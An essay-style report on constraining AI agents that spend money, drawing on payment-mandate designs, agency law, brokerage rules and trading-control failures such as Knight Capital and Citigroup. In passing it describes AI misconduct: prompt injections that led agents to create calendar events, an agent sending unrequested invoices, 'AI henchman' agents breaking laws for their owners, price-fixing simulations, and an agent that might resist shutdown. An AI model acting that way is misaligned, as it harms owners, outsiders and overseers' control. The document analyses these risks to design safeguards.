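Suppose an orchestrator is allowed to spend up to $500 a week on a shop. It caps each of five subservices (stock, advertising, packaging, repairs and software) at $200 a week. Each cap is below $500, but together the subservices can spend $1,000 a week.

A rule that compares each subservice only with the orchestrator would allow this. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation as one of the design's open questions. Muruaga's theorem follows a single line from parent to child, so it would still hold if all five subservices inherited the same amount of past use and then each separately used up the remainder. AP2's current specification does not cover delegation between shopping agents.

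The owner could lower each cap to $100, which would keep the total to $500. But the advertising subservice could then never spend $150, even in a week when the other four spent nothing. A shared total allows more flexibility. If sᵢ is what subservice i has spent this week, a new payment a may go ahead only if

sᵢ + a ≤ 200 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + a ≤ 500

The orchestrator's own purchases have to count towards the $500 too, or it could spend that amount again.

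The timing of the checks also matters. Suppose the subservices have spent $450 and two of them each ask to spend $50 at the same moment. If both checks show $50 left, both payments go through and the total reaches $550. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the identity and payments company ChainIT, describes how to prevent this by reserving the money before authorising a payment. The first request to arrive then takes the last $50, leaving nothing for the other.

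Cancelling the orchestrator's mandate may not stop the subservices. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of this research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan, and that a delayed action can still run after its approval has ended. They describe a system, VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid chain of authority supports it. This prevents one cancellation from disrupting somebody else's work, but an owner with two orchestrators may have to cancel both to stop a subservice they share.

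### A credential that renews itself

Suppose the shared cap works and the orchestrator's credential expires after seven days. If the credential renews automatically with a new $500 each time, the expiry date limits how fast the agent spends but not its total spending. The agent can spend $26,000 in a year, or $52,000 with five separate caps of $200.

Automatically renewing short-lived credentials still limits the harm from theft, because someone who steals a seven-day key can use it for a week at most unless they can also renew it. Ganesan's design also keeps the keys in secure hardware that prevents copying, and the agent's credential in the cloud lasts for only one task. These measures protect the agent's authority against theft, but they don't verify that the owner still wants the agent to work.

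If the owner has to renew the credential each week, the agent stops when the owner does nothing. If the owner loses interest in the shop in January, the agent can spend no more than $500 before the credential expires, whereas with automatic renewal it could spend $26,000 by the following January. At two minutes each, the renewals would take the owner less than two hours a year.

An owner who renews without checking gets much less protection. Suppose the agent starts to waste the whole $500 every week and the owner has a probability q of noticing at each renewal. The owner will take 1/q weeks on average to notice, so the expected loss is $500/q.

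| Chance of noticing at each renewal | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000 |
| 10% | $5,000 |
| 5% | $10,000 |

The last row matches how rarely Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command late in a long session. People may pay more attention to a question they see once a week, but none of these designers reports testing how carefully people read renewal requests. Researchers could test this by planting an obvious problem, such as a payment for something the shop does not sell, in the summary owners see before they renew.

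An owner can also combine the two kinds of renewal. With AP2's maximum count, the owner could let an agent spend up to $500 a week for 12 weeks, or $6,000 in all, before having to sign again. The owner would then decide about four times a year instead of 52 and might give each decision more thought, but a problem could go unnoticed for longer.

A total budget can limit the loss even if the owner never checks the spending. An agent with a total budget of $5,000 that spends $500 a week has to stop after ten weeks. This works only if each new credential inherits the amount already spent. Muruaga requires such inheritance from parent to child within a session, and the same rule could apply from one week's credential to the next.

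### What a valid signature cannot settle

A payment can meet every condition and still be pointless. If the mandate allows orders of up to $100 from a candle supplier, the proxy will pass a $90 order whether the shop has sold out of candles or has 300 left. Racioppi accepts this and says the limits apply to an agent's authority, while judgement remains the principal's job. Mandato attaches a declared purpose to every log entry, which could help an auditor, but the proxy does not check whether an action serves that purpose.

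Muruaga's system compares each action with a task description written before the session begins. But 18 attacks succeeded in the AgentDojo test, and 12 of them created calendar events, which looked like the kind of action the user's task required. The comparison would catch even fewer attacks under an instruction such as "run this shop", because almost any business action fits it.

Spending caps also don't prevent harm that involves no spending, such as the unrequested invoices sent by one of Bottleneck Labs' agents. AP2 would not have stopped these invoices, because its mandates cover what the user pays. A Mandato grant could require every invoice to carry an order number, but the owner would have to foresee the problem and write that rule.

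The principal can also sign a wider mandate. If the $500 runs out on Thursday and the shop needs stock for the weekend, the owner can approve $5,000 with the same fingerprint that approved $500. The checks will then enforce the higher limit. In AP2 the agent drafts the mandate for the user to sign, so a mistaken or compromised agent could draft one that allows more than its task needs. The trusted surface shows the user the real terms, but it can't check whether they are sensible.

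The designers mostly reply that such decisions belong to the principal. Ganesan's threat model for Agent Authenticator excludes a person who knowingly approves harmful actions. Under AP2, the user's conditions limit the worst a compromised agent can do, but loose conditions allow more harm. Racioppi also values the signature as a record of who decided that a type of action could run unattended. A manager who expects an audit may hesitate before signing. Racioppi models the mandate on the civil-law contract of the same name, under which one person acts for another, but concedes that the law has not settled whether a signed file has that effect.

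An organisation can also limit what its staff may authorise. In Ganesan's design, a company's identity provider can apply its own policy in addition to the mandate, so it could refuse a $5,000 purchase that an employee had signed for. A shop owner who works alone has no employer to set such a policy.

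## Discretionary investment accounts and the scope of an agent's authority

A signed mandate records what an owner has allowed, but it can't make a vague permission precise. Courts and regulators have long faced this problem with human agents. A client who tells a broker to "maximise returns" gives an instruction as open-ended as any in the money-making experiments, and the law treats it as including limits that the client never wrote down.

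Many of these limits come from the law of agency. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The main US rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), in which judges, lawyers and scholars summarize principles that courts developed case by case.

### How far an instruction reaches

Actual authority is what the principal has allowed the agent to do. Under the Restatement, legal agents have it if, when they act, they reasonably believe from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the act done. A sincere but unreasonable belief is not enough.

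Actual authority also covers steps necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Open Casebook, an online collection of teaching materials, gives the example of a mechanic who agrees to repair a car's brakes. The mechanic needs no separate permission to use a particular wrench, but could hardly claim that the request covered opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

Incidental authority can still surprise a principal. In a 2018 case that the American Law Institute describes, homeowners hired roofers to buy and install shingles. The shingles' wrappers carried terms requiring disputes to go to arbitration, and a federal appeals court held that the roofers had accepted those terms for the homeowners.

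*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies these rules to a case in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which site to use, which customers to approach or how to advertise. A human legal agent would have to infer what the principal wanted and, in some circumstances, ask. Kolt therefore treats authority as something the principal and agent keep interpreting as the work goes on.

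A duty of loyalty fills many of the remaining gaps. Legal agents must act for the principal's benefit, so they may not accept secret payments from a supplier, compete with the principal or use the principal's property for themselves. Kolt explains that this saves the principal from prohibiting every possible abuse in advance. An owner who gives an AI agent the same short instruction can't count on that protection and has to write out more of the prohibitions.

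Courts read a power of attorney, a formal document that authorises one person to act for another, more narrowly than an ordinary instruction. In the English case *Jacobs v Morris* (1902), an agent had a power of attorney to buy goods for a business and sign bills in connection with the business. He borrowed £4,000, and the Court of Appeal held that the document did not authorise the loan. In the United States, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many states have adopted, requires express permission for certain serious acts, such as making gifts or changing who inherits, even if the agent has a general grant of authority.

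A shop owner could use the same method for an AI agent. "Run this shop" would cover ordinary purchases and sales, but the agent could borrow, sign a lease or hire only if the instructions named each of those powers. Owners usually write prompts the other way round, granting everything and then trying to think of exceptions.

The law also limits delegation. A legal agent may appoint a subagent only with authority to do so, and is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. An AI orchestrator can't pay damages for the many subservices it can create, so the safeguard of the agent's responsibility is lost unless the owner or the company that supplies the orchestrator takes it on.

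### What outsiders may rely on

An agent has apparent authority when outsiders reasonably believe it is authorized to act for the principal and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, adds that apparent authority can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". So Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, could not have gained authority to hire a security guard just by offering someone the job.

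An owner can create such authority without meaning to. Suppose the owner privately limits an AI agent to $500 per order but tells suppliers that "our AI manager handles all purchasing", and the agent orders a $3,000 freezer. The supplier could reasonably have believed that the agent had permission, so if a court applied the ordinary rule, the owner would owe $3,000 even if a spending cap had blocked the payment.

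*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on customer-service chatbots, asks whether businesses should honour what their chatbots promise, and draws a familiar answer from this doctrine. In the dispute it describes, the business refunded a deposit, cancelled the order and explained that a code from its AI was not valid. The customer's response meant that no court had to decide the dispute.

To protect themselves, owners have to tell outsiders about a limit as well as enforce it. The signed mandates described earlier help because a merchant who has read a $500 limit can't reasonably believe the agent may spend $3,000. But someone who receives an ordinary email from the agent doesn't see the limit.

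### How authority ends

A principal can generally revoke actual authority at any time, even after agreeing not to. Revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it, but apparent authority lasts as long as outsiders can reasonably believe the agent still acts for the principal. An owner who switches off a shop agent should therefore also write to the suppliers, in case any orders or promises are outstanding.

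Authority can also end without a decision by the principal. It ends when the agent learns that the principal has died, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. The previous Restatement, from 1958, had a more direct rule, under which authority with no stated time limit lapsed after a reasonable period. If someone asks an assistant to find a used van for up to $8,000 and then says nothing about it for two years, the assistant should check with them before buying one.

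These rules rely on an agent who notices that something has changed. Luna, the boutique's manager, lost track of its own attendance policy for months. An agent whose credential renews automatically could keep ordering stock after the owner died, because it would still have access even though its legal authority had ended. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who fears that forgotten agents may end up "like space junk". Under the reasonable-time rule, a person has to judge when a reasonable time has passed and then stop acting. An end date in the credential would stop the agent without that judgement.

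### The discretionary account

A discretionary mandate lets a broker or manager buy and sell without asking the client before each trade. The main rule for US brokerage firms is *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers under government supervision.

Before a broker uses any discretion, the client must authorise a named individual in writing and the firm must accept the account in writing. A designated person at the firm must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing. The firm must also frequently review all discretionary accounts for trading that is excessive in size or frequency, given the client's resources and the character of the account. The rule separately forbids such trading.

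This arrangement lets the broker act quickly, because the checker approves orders after the broker has entered them. It also spares the client the work of checking, which the client may have hired a broker to avoid. One weakness is that the checker works for a firm that may earn money from every trade, but the firm answers to a regulator if it checks badly.

A client's written authority also names an individual broker and does not pass to a colleague, so a change of broker requires a new decision from the client. By contrast, Andon Labs replaced the model behind Luna while the shop kept running under the same mandate.

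The rule treats discretion over only the time and price of a trade differently. If a client orders 200 shares in a particular company and lets the broker choose when to buy and at what price, the broker needs no prior written authority. That discretion ends at the close of the business day unless the client signs and dates a specific instruction extending it. Some orders for institutional accounts are exempt from this time limit.

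The rule sets no expiry date for full discretionary authority, so the narrower permission expires sooner. This is probably because a client can give the narrower permission over the phone, leaving no written record of what was agreed, whereas the broader authority comes with a signature and continuing review.

Clients can extend the one-day permission with a signature, but nothing in the rule lets them waive the firm's reviews or agree to excessive trading. Most users of coding agents, by contrast, can turn off nearly every check.

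### Measuring excessive trading

Churning is excessive trading by a broker who controls a client's account and trades to earn commissions. In the United States, a client who sues for churning generally has to show that the broker controlled the trading, that the trading was excessive given the client's goals, and that the broker meant to defraud the client or recklessly disregarded the client's interests.

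The usual measure is the annual turnover rate:

T = (P / E) × (12 / m)

An account's annual turnover rate is (P / E) × (12 / m), where P is the total cost of purchases, E is the average value of the client's own money in the account, and m is the number of months covered. If a broker buys $200,000 of shares in six months for an account that averages $50,000, the purchases come to four times the account's value. At that pace, the annual turnover rate is eight, as if the broker had replaced the whole portfolio eight times in a year. Regulators and courts often treat a rate above six as strong evidence of excessive trading, though a lower rate may be too high for a cautious client.

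A second measure is the annual cost of trading as a percentage of the account. If the broker also sells $200,000 of shares in those six months and charges 1 per cent on every purchase and sale, the client pays $4,000, or $8,000 a year at that rate. That is 16 per cent of the account, so the investments have to gain 16 per cent a year before the client makes a profit.

AI agents don't earn commissions, but companies that charge for each use of a model earn more when an agent does more, so the cost measure suits them well too. Bottleneck Labs' seven money-making agents had $2,100 between them and cost around $2,800 to run for up to three days, or 133 per cent of their funds. The lab was running an experiment, so nobody was cheating it. An ordinary owner could set a rule that stops the agent once its running costs reach 20 per cent of the average balance.

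Neither ratio detects a single terrible decision, such as putting the entire account into one worthless company, because the broker makes only one purchase and incurs few trading costs.

### Loss warnings and tolerances

European rules require more of a portfolio manager's limits to be in writing. Under a 2017 EU regulation that supplements MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, the agreement with the client must list the types of investment and transaction the manager may use and any that are prohibited.

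The regulation also requires the manager to warn the client when the portfolio falls by 10 per cent from its value at the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10 per cent. For a portfolio that starts the quarter at €100,000, warnings are due at €90,000 and €80,000, normally by the end of the same business day. The manager doesn't have to stop trading, but the warning gives the client a reason to look at the mandate when it may need changing.

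Because the starting value resets, a steady decline can fail to trigger the warning. A portfolio that loses 9 per cent in each of four quarters ends the year down 31 per cent without crossing the threshold. The client would see the losses only in the regular statements. An AI agent's owner could catch such a decline by also measuring losses from the first day of the mandate.

Firms in the EU must still give retail clients this warning, but since February 2022 they have owed it to professional clients only on request. Lawmakers loosened this limit as part of cuts to reporting duties meant to help markets recover from the pandemic.

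A dispute over Unilever's pension fund shows how hard it can be to say what a written tolerance requires. The fund had given about £1 billion to Mercury Asset Management, which Merrill Lynch later bought. Mercury was to aim for returns 1 percentage point a year above a benchmark (a standard mix of investments) and to fall no more than 3 points below it over any four successive quarters. It fell much further behind. The trustees sued for £130 million, arguing that Mercury had managed the risk negligently, and the case went to trial in London in October 2001.

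Merrill Lynch denied negligence, and a manager can miss a target through bad luck as well as poor work. The parties settled that December for a reported sum of about £70 million, so no judge decided what the tolerance had required Mercury to do.

Software could have enforced the tolerance by moving the money into the benchmark's investments once the fund was 3 points behind. On £1 billion, that would have held the shortfall to roughly £30 million, but it would have ruled out a recovery. Whoever writes such a limit has to decide whether a breach should stop the manager, call in the client or only count as evidence in court. Brokers already have to apply automatic limits to some computerised trading.

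### What restrains a human manager

A fund manager who ignores these duties can lose a bonus, a client, a licence or a reputation. Kolt doubts that the usual methods of controlling human agents will work on AI agents. A share of the profits doesn't motivate a program that has no use for money, and the threat of a fine or prison doesn't deter it. Monitoring becomes expensive when an agent acts very quickly or does things its owner couldn't evaluate.

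Developers could in principle build an AI agent that valued its own money. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to solve. An agent that wanted to keep its freedom might likewise resist being switched off.

An AI agent has some advantages over a broker. It has no commission to earn, and it can automatically keep a more detailed record than any broker could. Kolt points out that harm from AI agents often comes from a lack of competence, which a bonus would not fix. But an agent with no selfish motive can still serve the wrong interests, because the company that built it has its own commercial aims.

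Whether software counts as a legal agent is a separate question. Kolt quotes a comment in the Restatement that treats computer programs "at present" as instruments of the people who use them, and he uses agency law to analyse the problem without claiming that it applies directly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) likewise treats agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. *AI agent agency* warns that the comparison may lead consumers to assume that an AI agent owes them the same loyalty as a human agent does.

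### Who answers for an AI agent's acts

If the software is only an instrument, responsibility must fall on a person or company. US law points that way, though courts have decided few cases. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid solely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person concerned. That condition leaves courts to decide what happens when an agent exceeds its instructions.

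Under a California law enacted in 2025, people or companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to Baker McKenzie, they can still dispute whether their conduct caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and who else was at fault.

The most prominent ruling of 2026 concerns an AI shopping assistant made by Perplexity. Amazon had used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, to get a court order keeping the assistant off its site. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' finding that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user, not Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon's computers.

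The digital-rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in a brief, adds that the court reached this result even though Perplexity received information about users' Amazon accounts and used it to instruct the assistant. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carried McCarthy's article, thinks a provider that did more to help its users might still become the legally responsible party.

The judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" under the hacking laws. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for other harm the assistant caused, and said that Amazon could still regulate its own users through its terms of service. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. Owners have reason to be cautious, because the judges treated what the assistant did on Amazon as the act of the person who gave it the task. The ruling doesn't establish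 that an owner must pay for everything an AI agent orders.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China, by contrast, rejected a user's claim based on a chatbot's promise. The chatbot had given the user, named Liang, false information about a university, then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. City News Service quotes the court's reasoning that AI lacks the legal capacity to express intent, so the chatbot's output was not a binding offer. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that the court also ruled out AI acting as an agent or representative, and that the judgment is final.

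The Hangzhou case involved a general chatbot whose developer had never offered compensation. A business that puts an AI agent in charge of sales gives customers a much better reason to rely on what the agent promises. If courts held that such promises never bind the business, owners would lose one of their main reasons to restrict what an agent may offer.

### Agents that refuse unlawful instructions

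Liability works best against an owner whom a victim can identify, sue and collect from. A victim may be unable to do any of these things if the owner started a money-making agent with $500 and a false name. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, therefore propose that the law require AI agents to obey important laws by design, at least where the stakes are high, such as in government. This requirement would apply alongside the liability of the people behind the agent.

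*Law-Following AI* starts from the agency rule that a legal agent has to obey only lawful instructions. A broker may refuse a client's demand for insider trading, and a broker who complies can't escape punishment by citing the client's order. An AI agent has no such liability. The paper uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever the benefits outweigh the risks. Such an agent might obey minor rules, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, because breaking them would endanger the larger plan.

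O'Keefe and colleagues propose placing legal duties on AI agents without granting them rights or legal personhood. They compare this with corporate law, under which states charter corporations only for lawful purposes and directors have a duty not to make them break the law. Some crimes depend on intention, which courts could infer from an AI agent's instructions, recorded reasoning and behaviour. The scheme requires agents that can apply the law reliably. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws the duties should cover and how much legal risk an agent may take.

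They also expect a demand for henchmen, since every legal restriction on an agent disadvantages its principal in some way, and many ordinary people might not mind if an agent broke a few minor rules for them. The simulated price-fixing cartels described earlier show what a henchman's owner could gain. Developers who sell law-following agents would then lose customers to those who don't, unless the law applies to both.

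An AI agent that obeys every law could still ruin its owner. It is legal to order 1,000 toilet seat covers or to put all of a shop's money into candles. A human manager's duties of loyalty and care, and the reviews that FINRA requires of brokers, are meant to catch decisions that are lawful but bad for the client. Somebody has to build those checks separately for an AI agent.

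## Trading algorithms and limits their owners may not remove

Trading firms were giving software a standing instruction to make a profit long before AI agents ran shops. A trading algorithm is a program that decides whether to buy or sell shares, when, how many and at what price, and it can run every day the market is open. Its owner can set limits on it, but if the owner trades through a broker, US and EU law also requires the broker to set limits that the owner may not remove.

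### Naked access

A US stock exchange takes orders only from its members, which must be registered brokers, so everyone else has to trade through one. Traditionally the broker passed on each order and could refuse one the client couldn't pay for. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, describes in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) how some brokers instead lent clients their market participant identifier, the code that shows which broker an order comes from. With "naked access", a client's program used this code to send orders straight to the exchange, bypassing all the broker's checks. The broker was still legally responsible for every trade, though it might not know what the client was doing.

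Clients wanted naked access because checks take time. If two programs spot the same underpriced share, the one whose order arrives first gets it. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, said in *Statement at SEC Open Meeting* that these arrangements existed mainly to give clients, often high-frequency traders, an advantage of a fraction of a second. She cited an estimate that naked access accounted for 38 per cent of daily US share trading, and compared it to lending a car to a friend who has no licence.

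According to The Trade's *End of the naked trader*, regulators reportedly believed that notices issued in 2002 and 2004 had already banned the practice. The 2004 notice called for firms to have procedures "reasonably designed" to keep out mistaken orders, and some brokers accepted their clients' word that the clients had suitable controls. Brokers could already limit their clients and would be held responsible if they didn't, but many gave up their checks anyway. A broker that kept its checks risked losing its fastest-trading clients to one that did not.

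### Limits that only the broker can change

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which ended "naked access", the practice of sending orders to an exchange without checking them first. To illustrate the danger, the SEC described a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. No human could check orders at that speed, so the rule requires automatic checks before each order reaches the exchange.

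The broker has to set a credit limit for each client and a capital limit for its own trading, and reject any order that would exceed its limit. It must also reject orders that look like duplicates or have an implausible price or size.

The limits count orders as well as completed trades. Suppose a client with a $1 million limit has $900,000 of orders waiting at exchanges. The broker would normally have to refuse another $200,000 order, even if none of the earlier ones had gone through. One firm asked to count only completed trades, but the SEC refused because a client can run up large commitments very quickly. The SEC lets brokers count orders at less than their full value if a sound model shows that many will never go through.

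A broker may split the $1 million into limits of $200,000 at each of five exchanges. If the client leaves one limit unused, the broker still can't raise another to make up for it, because the separate checks don't share a running total.

The rule puts these financial limits under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Clients may add tighter limits but can't loosen the broker's. The broker can't rely on software that a client built or controls. One firm objected that the resulting delays "could destroy the business model" of some traders. The SEC kept the requirement because clients would otherwise in effect "police themselves". The broker's chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply.

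The rule lets the broker set the size of each limit and raise it during the day. A client who wants to trade more therefore has to persuade the broker, which could lose money if the client failed to pay. The rule sets no end date for a client's trading, so it limits resources but not duration.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a fault in one program cost Knight Capital, a large US broker, more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

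The program was a router that divided a large order into smaller ones, sent them to exchanges, and stopped once the smaller orders had filled the large one. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to tell when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

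In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check. When trading opened on 1 August, the switch turned on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg did not register when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. In the terms of Ye and Tan's contracts, the task had lost its success condition, and no other limit ended it.

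Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. It lost about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

Several limits could have reduced the loss:

- Knight had no capital limit for the whole firm that automatically stopped orders. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router.
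- No check compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.
- Knight's main monitoring tool relied on people to notice problems, and it did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce.
- Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

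Rule 15c3-5 had applied to Knight for about a year, and Knight's review had concluded that the company complied. But Knight was the broker, so its router's orders went to the exchanges without passing through another company. The SEC could only punish Knight afterwards. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason than the penalty did to improve their controls.

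### Kill functions and testing in Europe

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires trading firms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they use. The kill function can't reverse completed trades. If Knight's trades were spread evenly over the 45 minutes, cancelling all unexecuted orders and disconnecting the router after ten minutes would have prevented more than three-quarters of them, but Knight would still have owned whatever it had bought by then.

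RTS 6 also requires a firm to establish testing methods before it deploys or substantially updates an algorithm. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, suggests in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a firm retest when it retrains a machine-learning component or changes its kill switch. ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. A system that edits its own procedures, like Skyfall's Steve, carries the same risk.

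When a firm splits up a large order, ESMA expects it to check the running total of the small orders against the original. Such a check would have caught Power Peg. Both the trader and a risk function independent of the trader also have to monitor the trading as it happens. The head of the trading desk does not count as independent.

### The 711 warnings at Citigroup

Controls on trading programs can be hard blocks, which a trader can't override, or soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The difference mattered on 2 May 2022, when a trader at Citigroup's London firm tried to sell $58 million of shares but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of their value, creating an order for $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains that a data feed was down, so the field the trader used to check the order's value showed minus 58,000,000,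 which was close enough to the expected figure.

A window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings at once without reading the list. A second window showed the true value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped it before it reached the trading algorithm | $248 billion |
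| The algorithm's system refused it on arrival | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended it during trading | $163 billion |
| It remained available for sale | $24.6 billion |
| The algorithm sold it before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was set to spread the sales over the day, so it had sold only a small part when the trader noticed and cancelled the rest after 14 minutes. An index of European shares briefly fell by about 4 per cent, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Another team was supposed to watch for such problems, but it was covering for colleagues on leave and did not escalate the alerts.

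London had no hard block on the total value of an order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion, which would have stopped the whole order. London had a hard block on each stock that nobody could override, but at $2 billion it was too high to be much use, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days later.

Another control suspended sales of a stock once its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and did not review it until after the error more than two years later. The change was reasonable at first, but it had no end date. If it had expired after 90 days, somebody would have had to justify extending it. Owners of AI agents could set a similar expiry date on any exception to a spending cap.

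The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) says that traders could click through the warnings "with ease" and that the PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. Citigroup had fixed many of the weaknesses by then, but despite the supervision it had not added the missing hard block in time. ESMA now recommends that dismissing a soft block should take some effort, such as entering the order again.

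### Why clients can't bargain the limits away

Every order has to pass through an exchange. A client who dislikes one broker's limit can switch to another broker but can't reach the exchange without one.

Brokers also have a licence to protect, but this may matter less than it seems, since Knight kept its registration after one of the most expensive software faults in the history of share trading. The risk of having to cover losses from a client's reckless orders is probably a stronger incentive. Losses can also spread to people who never dealt with the broker or the client, as they did when Knight's trades moved share prices. This gives regulators a reason to intervene.

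Exchanges, licences and brokers' liability all existed before 2010, but they did not stop naked access from spreading. The rule added a ban on handing over control that applied to every broker, so a broker could no longer win clients by dropping its checks.

The limits that failed at Knight and Citigroup were ones the firms set for their own trading, not brokers' limits that clients had loosened. Two cases are too few to show that limits controlled by someone else are more reliable, but a firm is plausibly less strict with itself than with a client who might not pay.

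### AI agents that trade, buy or hire

Financial regulators have so far mostly applied existing rules to AI agents. FINRA (2025) added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report, and its announcement lists the risk that agents may exceed the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, reports in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that brokerage firms are beginning to explore several types of agent, including ones that devise and carry out trading strategies, and adds that the existing rules still apply. In Europe, ESMA tells firms to consider the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they design their controls, but notes that the EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk.

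An AI agent that trades shares through a US broker therefore faces the same credit limit as any other program, whatever its owner has told it. The limit caps the amount at stake but doesn't prevent bad investments. An agent that trades cryptocurrency on a decentralised exchange may not need a broker.

Banks and card companies can partly limit what an agent buys. A credit limit is the closest equivalent to the broker's limit, because the bank sets it, the customer can't raise it alone, and the bank loses money if the customer doesn't pay. A bank has less reason to restrict a debit card, because the agent is spending money the owner already has. Most of the payment caps described earlier are weaker than a credit limit, because the owner can raise them by signing a new mandate.

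Hiring has no comparable point of control. An agent can recruit by email, by phone or on any job site, and no company has to approve the total wages it promises. Andon Labs gave its shop workers some protection by employing them itself, but it did so voluntarily and could stop.

Companies that sell access to AI models are much like brokers before 2010. They can check what an agent does, and OpenAI already requires a person to approve each purchase through its Wallet, but no rule like 15c3-5 stops them from handing control of these checks to users who find them slow. They also compete for those users and often earn more when agents do more, while the owner or a stranger usually bears the loss from a bad purchase. A rule that bound all of these companies would remove the competitive reason to loosen limits. It would not cover an owner who runs an openly available model on a private computer,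 so the bank would have to limit that agent's spending.

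## Corporate purposes and the decline of the ultra vires doctrine

A US broker controls its clients' credit limits, so the clients can't loosen them. From the middle of the nineteenth century, English law also limited what each company could do, but Parliament let the company's founders write the limit themselves. They wrote it in an objects clause, which stated the company's purposes. An act outside those purposes was ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers", and therefore void. Over the next 150 years, founders' lawyers kept widening these clauses until Parliament stopped requiring them.

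### A carriage maker and a Belgian railway

The Companies Act 1862 required founders to register a public document, the memorandum of association, that stated the company's objects. The company could not change them later. Shareholders could therefore see what business their money would fund, and lenders, who could claim only against the company's own assets, could see how it might use a loan.

The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company's objects were to make, sell and hire out railway carriages and other railway equipment, and to work as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". Its directors agreed to finance a contractor named Riche and his brother, who were to build a railway from Antwerp to Tournai. The company later backed out, and Riche sued.

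In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a company formed to make railway equipment could not contract to build a railway. The company's stated purposes included business as "general contractors", which the judges took to mean contractors for engineering work, because the words could otherwise have permitted almost any business. The contract was void, so Riche, the other party, could not enforce it.

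A principal can normally ratify an agent's unauthorised act by adopting it afterwards. But the House of Lords held that a company could not ratify an ultra vires contract, even if every shareholder agreed, because the company had never had the power to make it. Few limits on AI agents are as strict, since an owner can usually raise a spending cap or approve a payment that was refused.

The House of Lords softened the rule slightly in 1880, when it accepted that a company could also do whatever was reasonably incidental to its objects. A carriage maker could rent an office without listing office rental in its memorandum.

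### A coffee company without its patent

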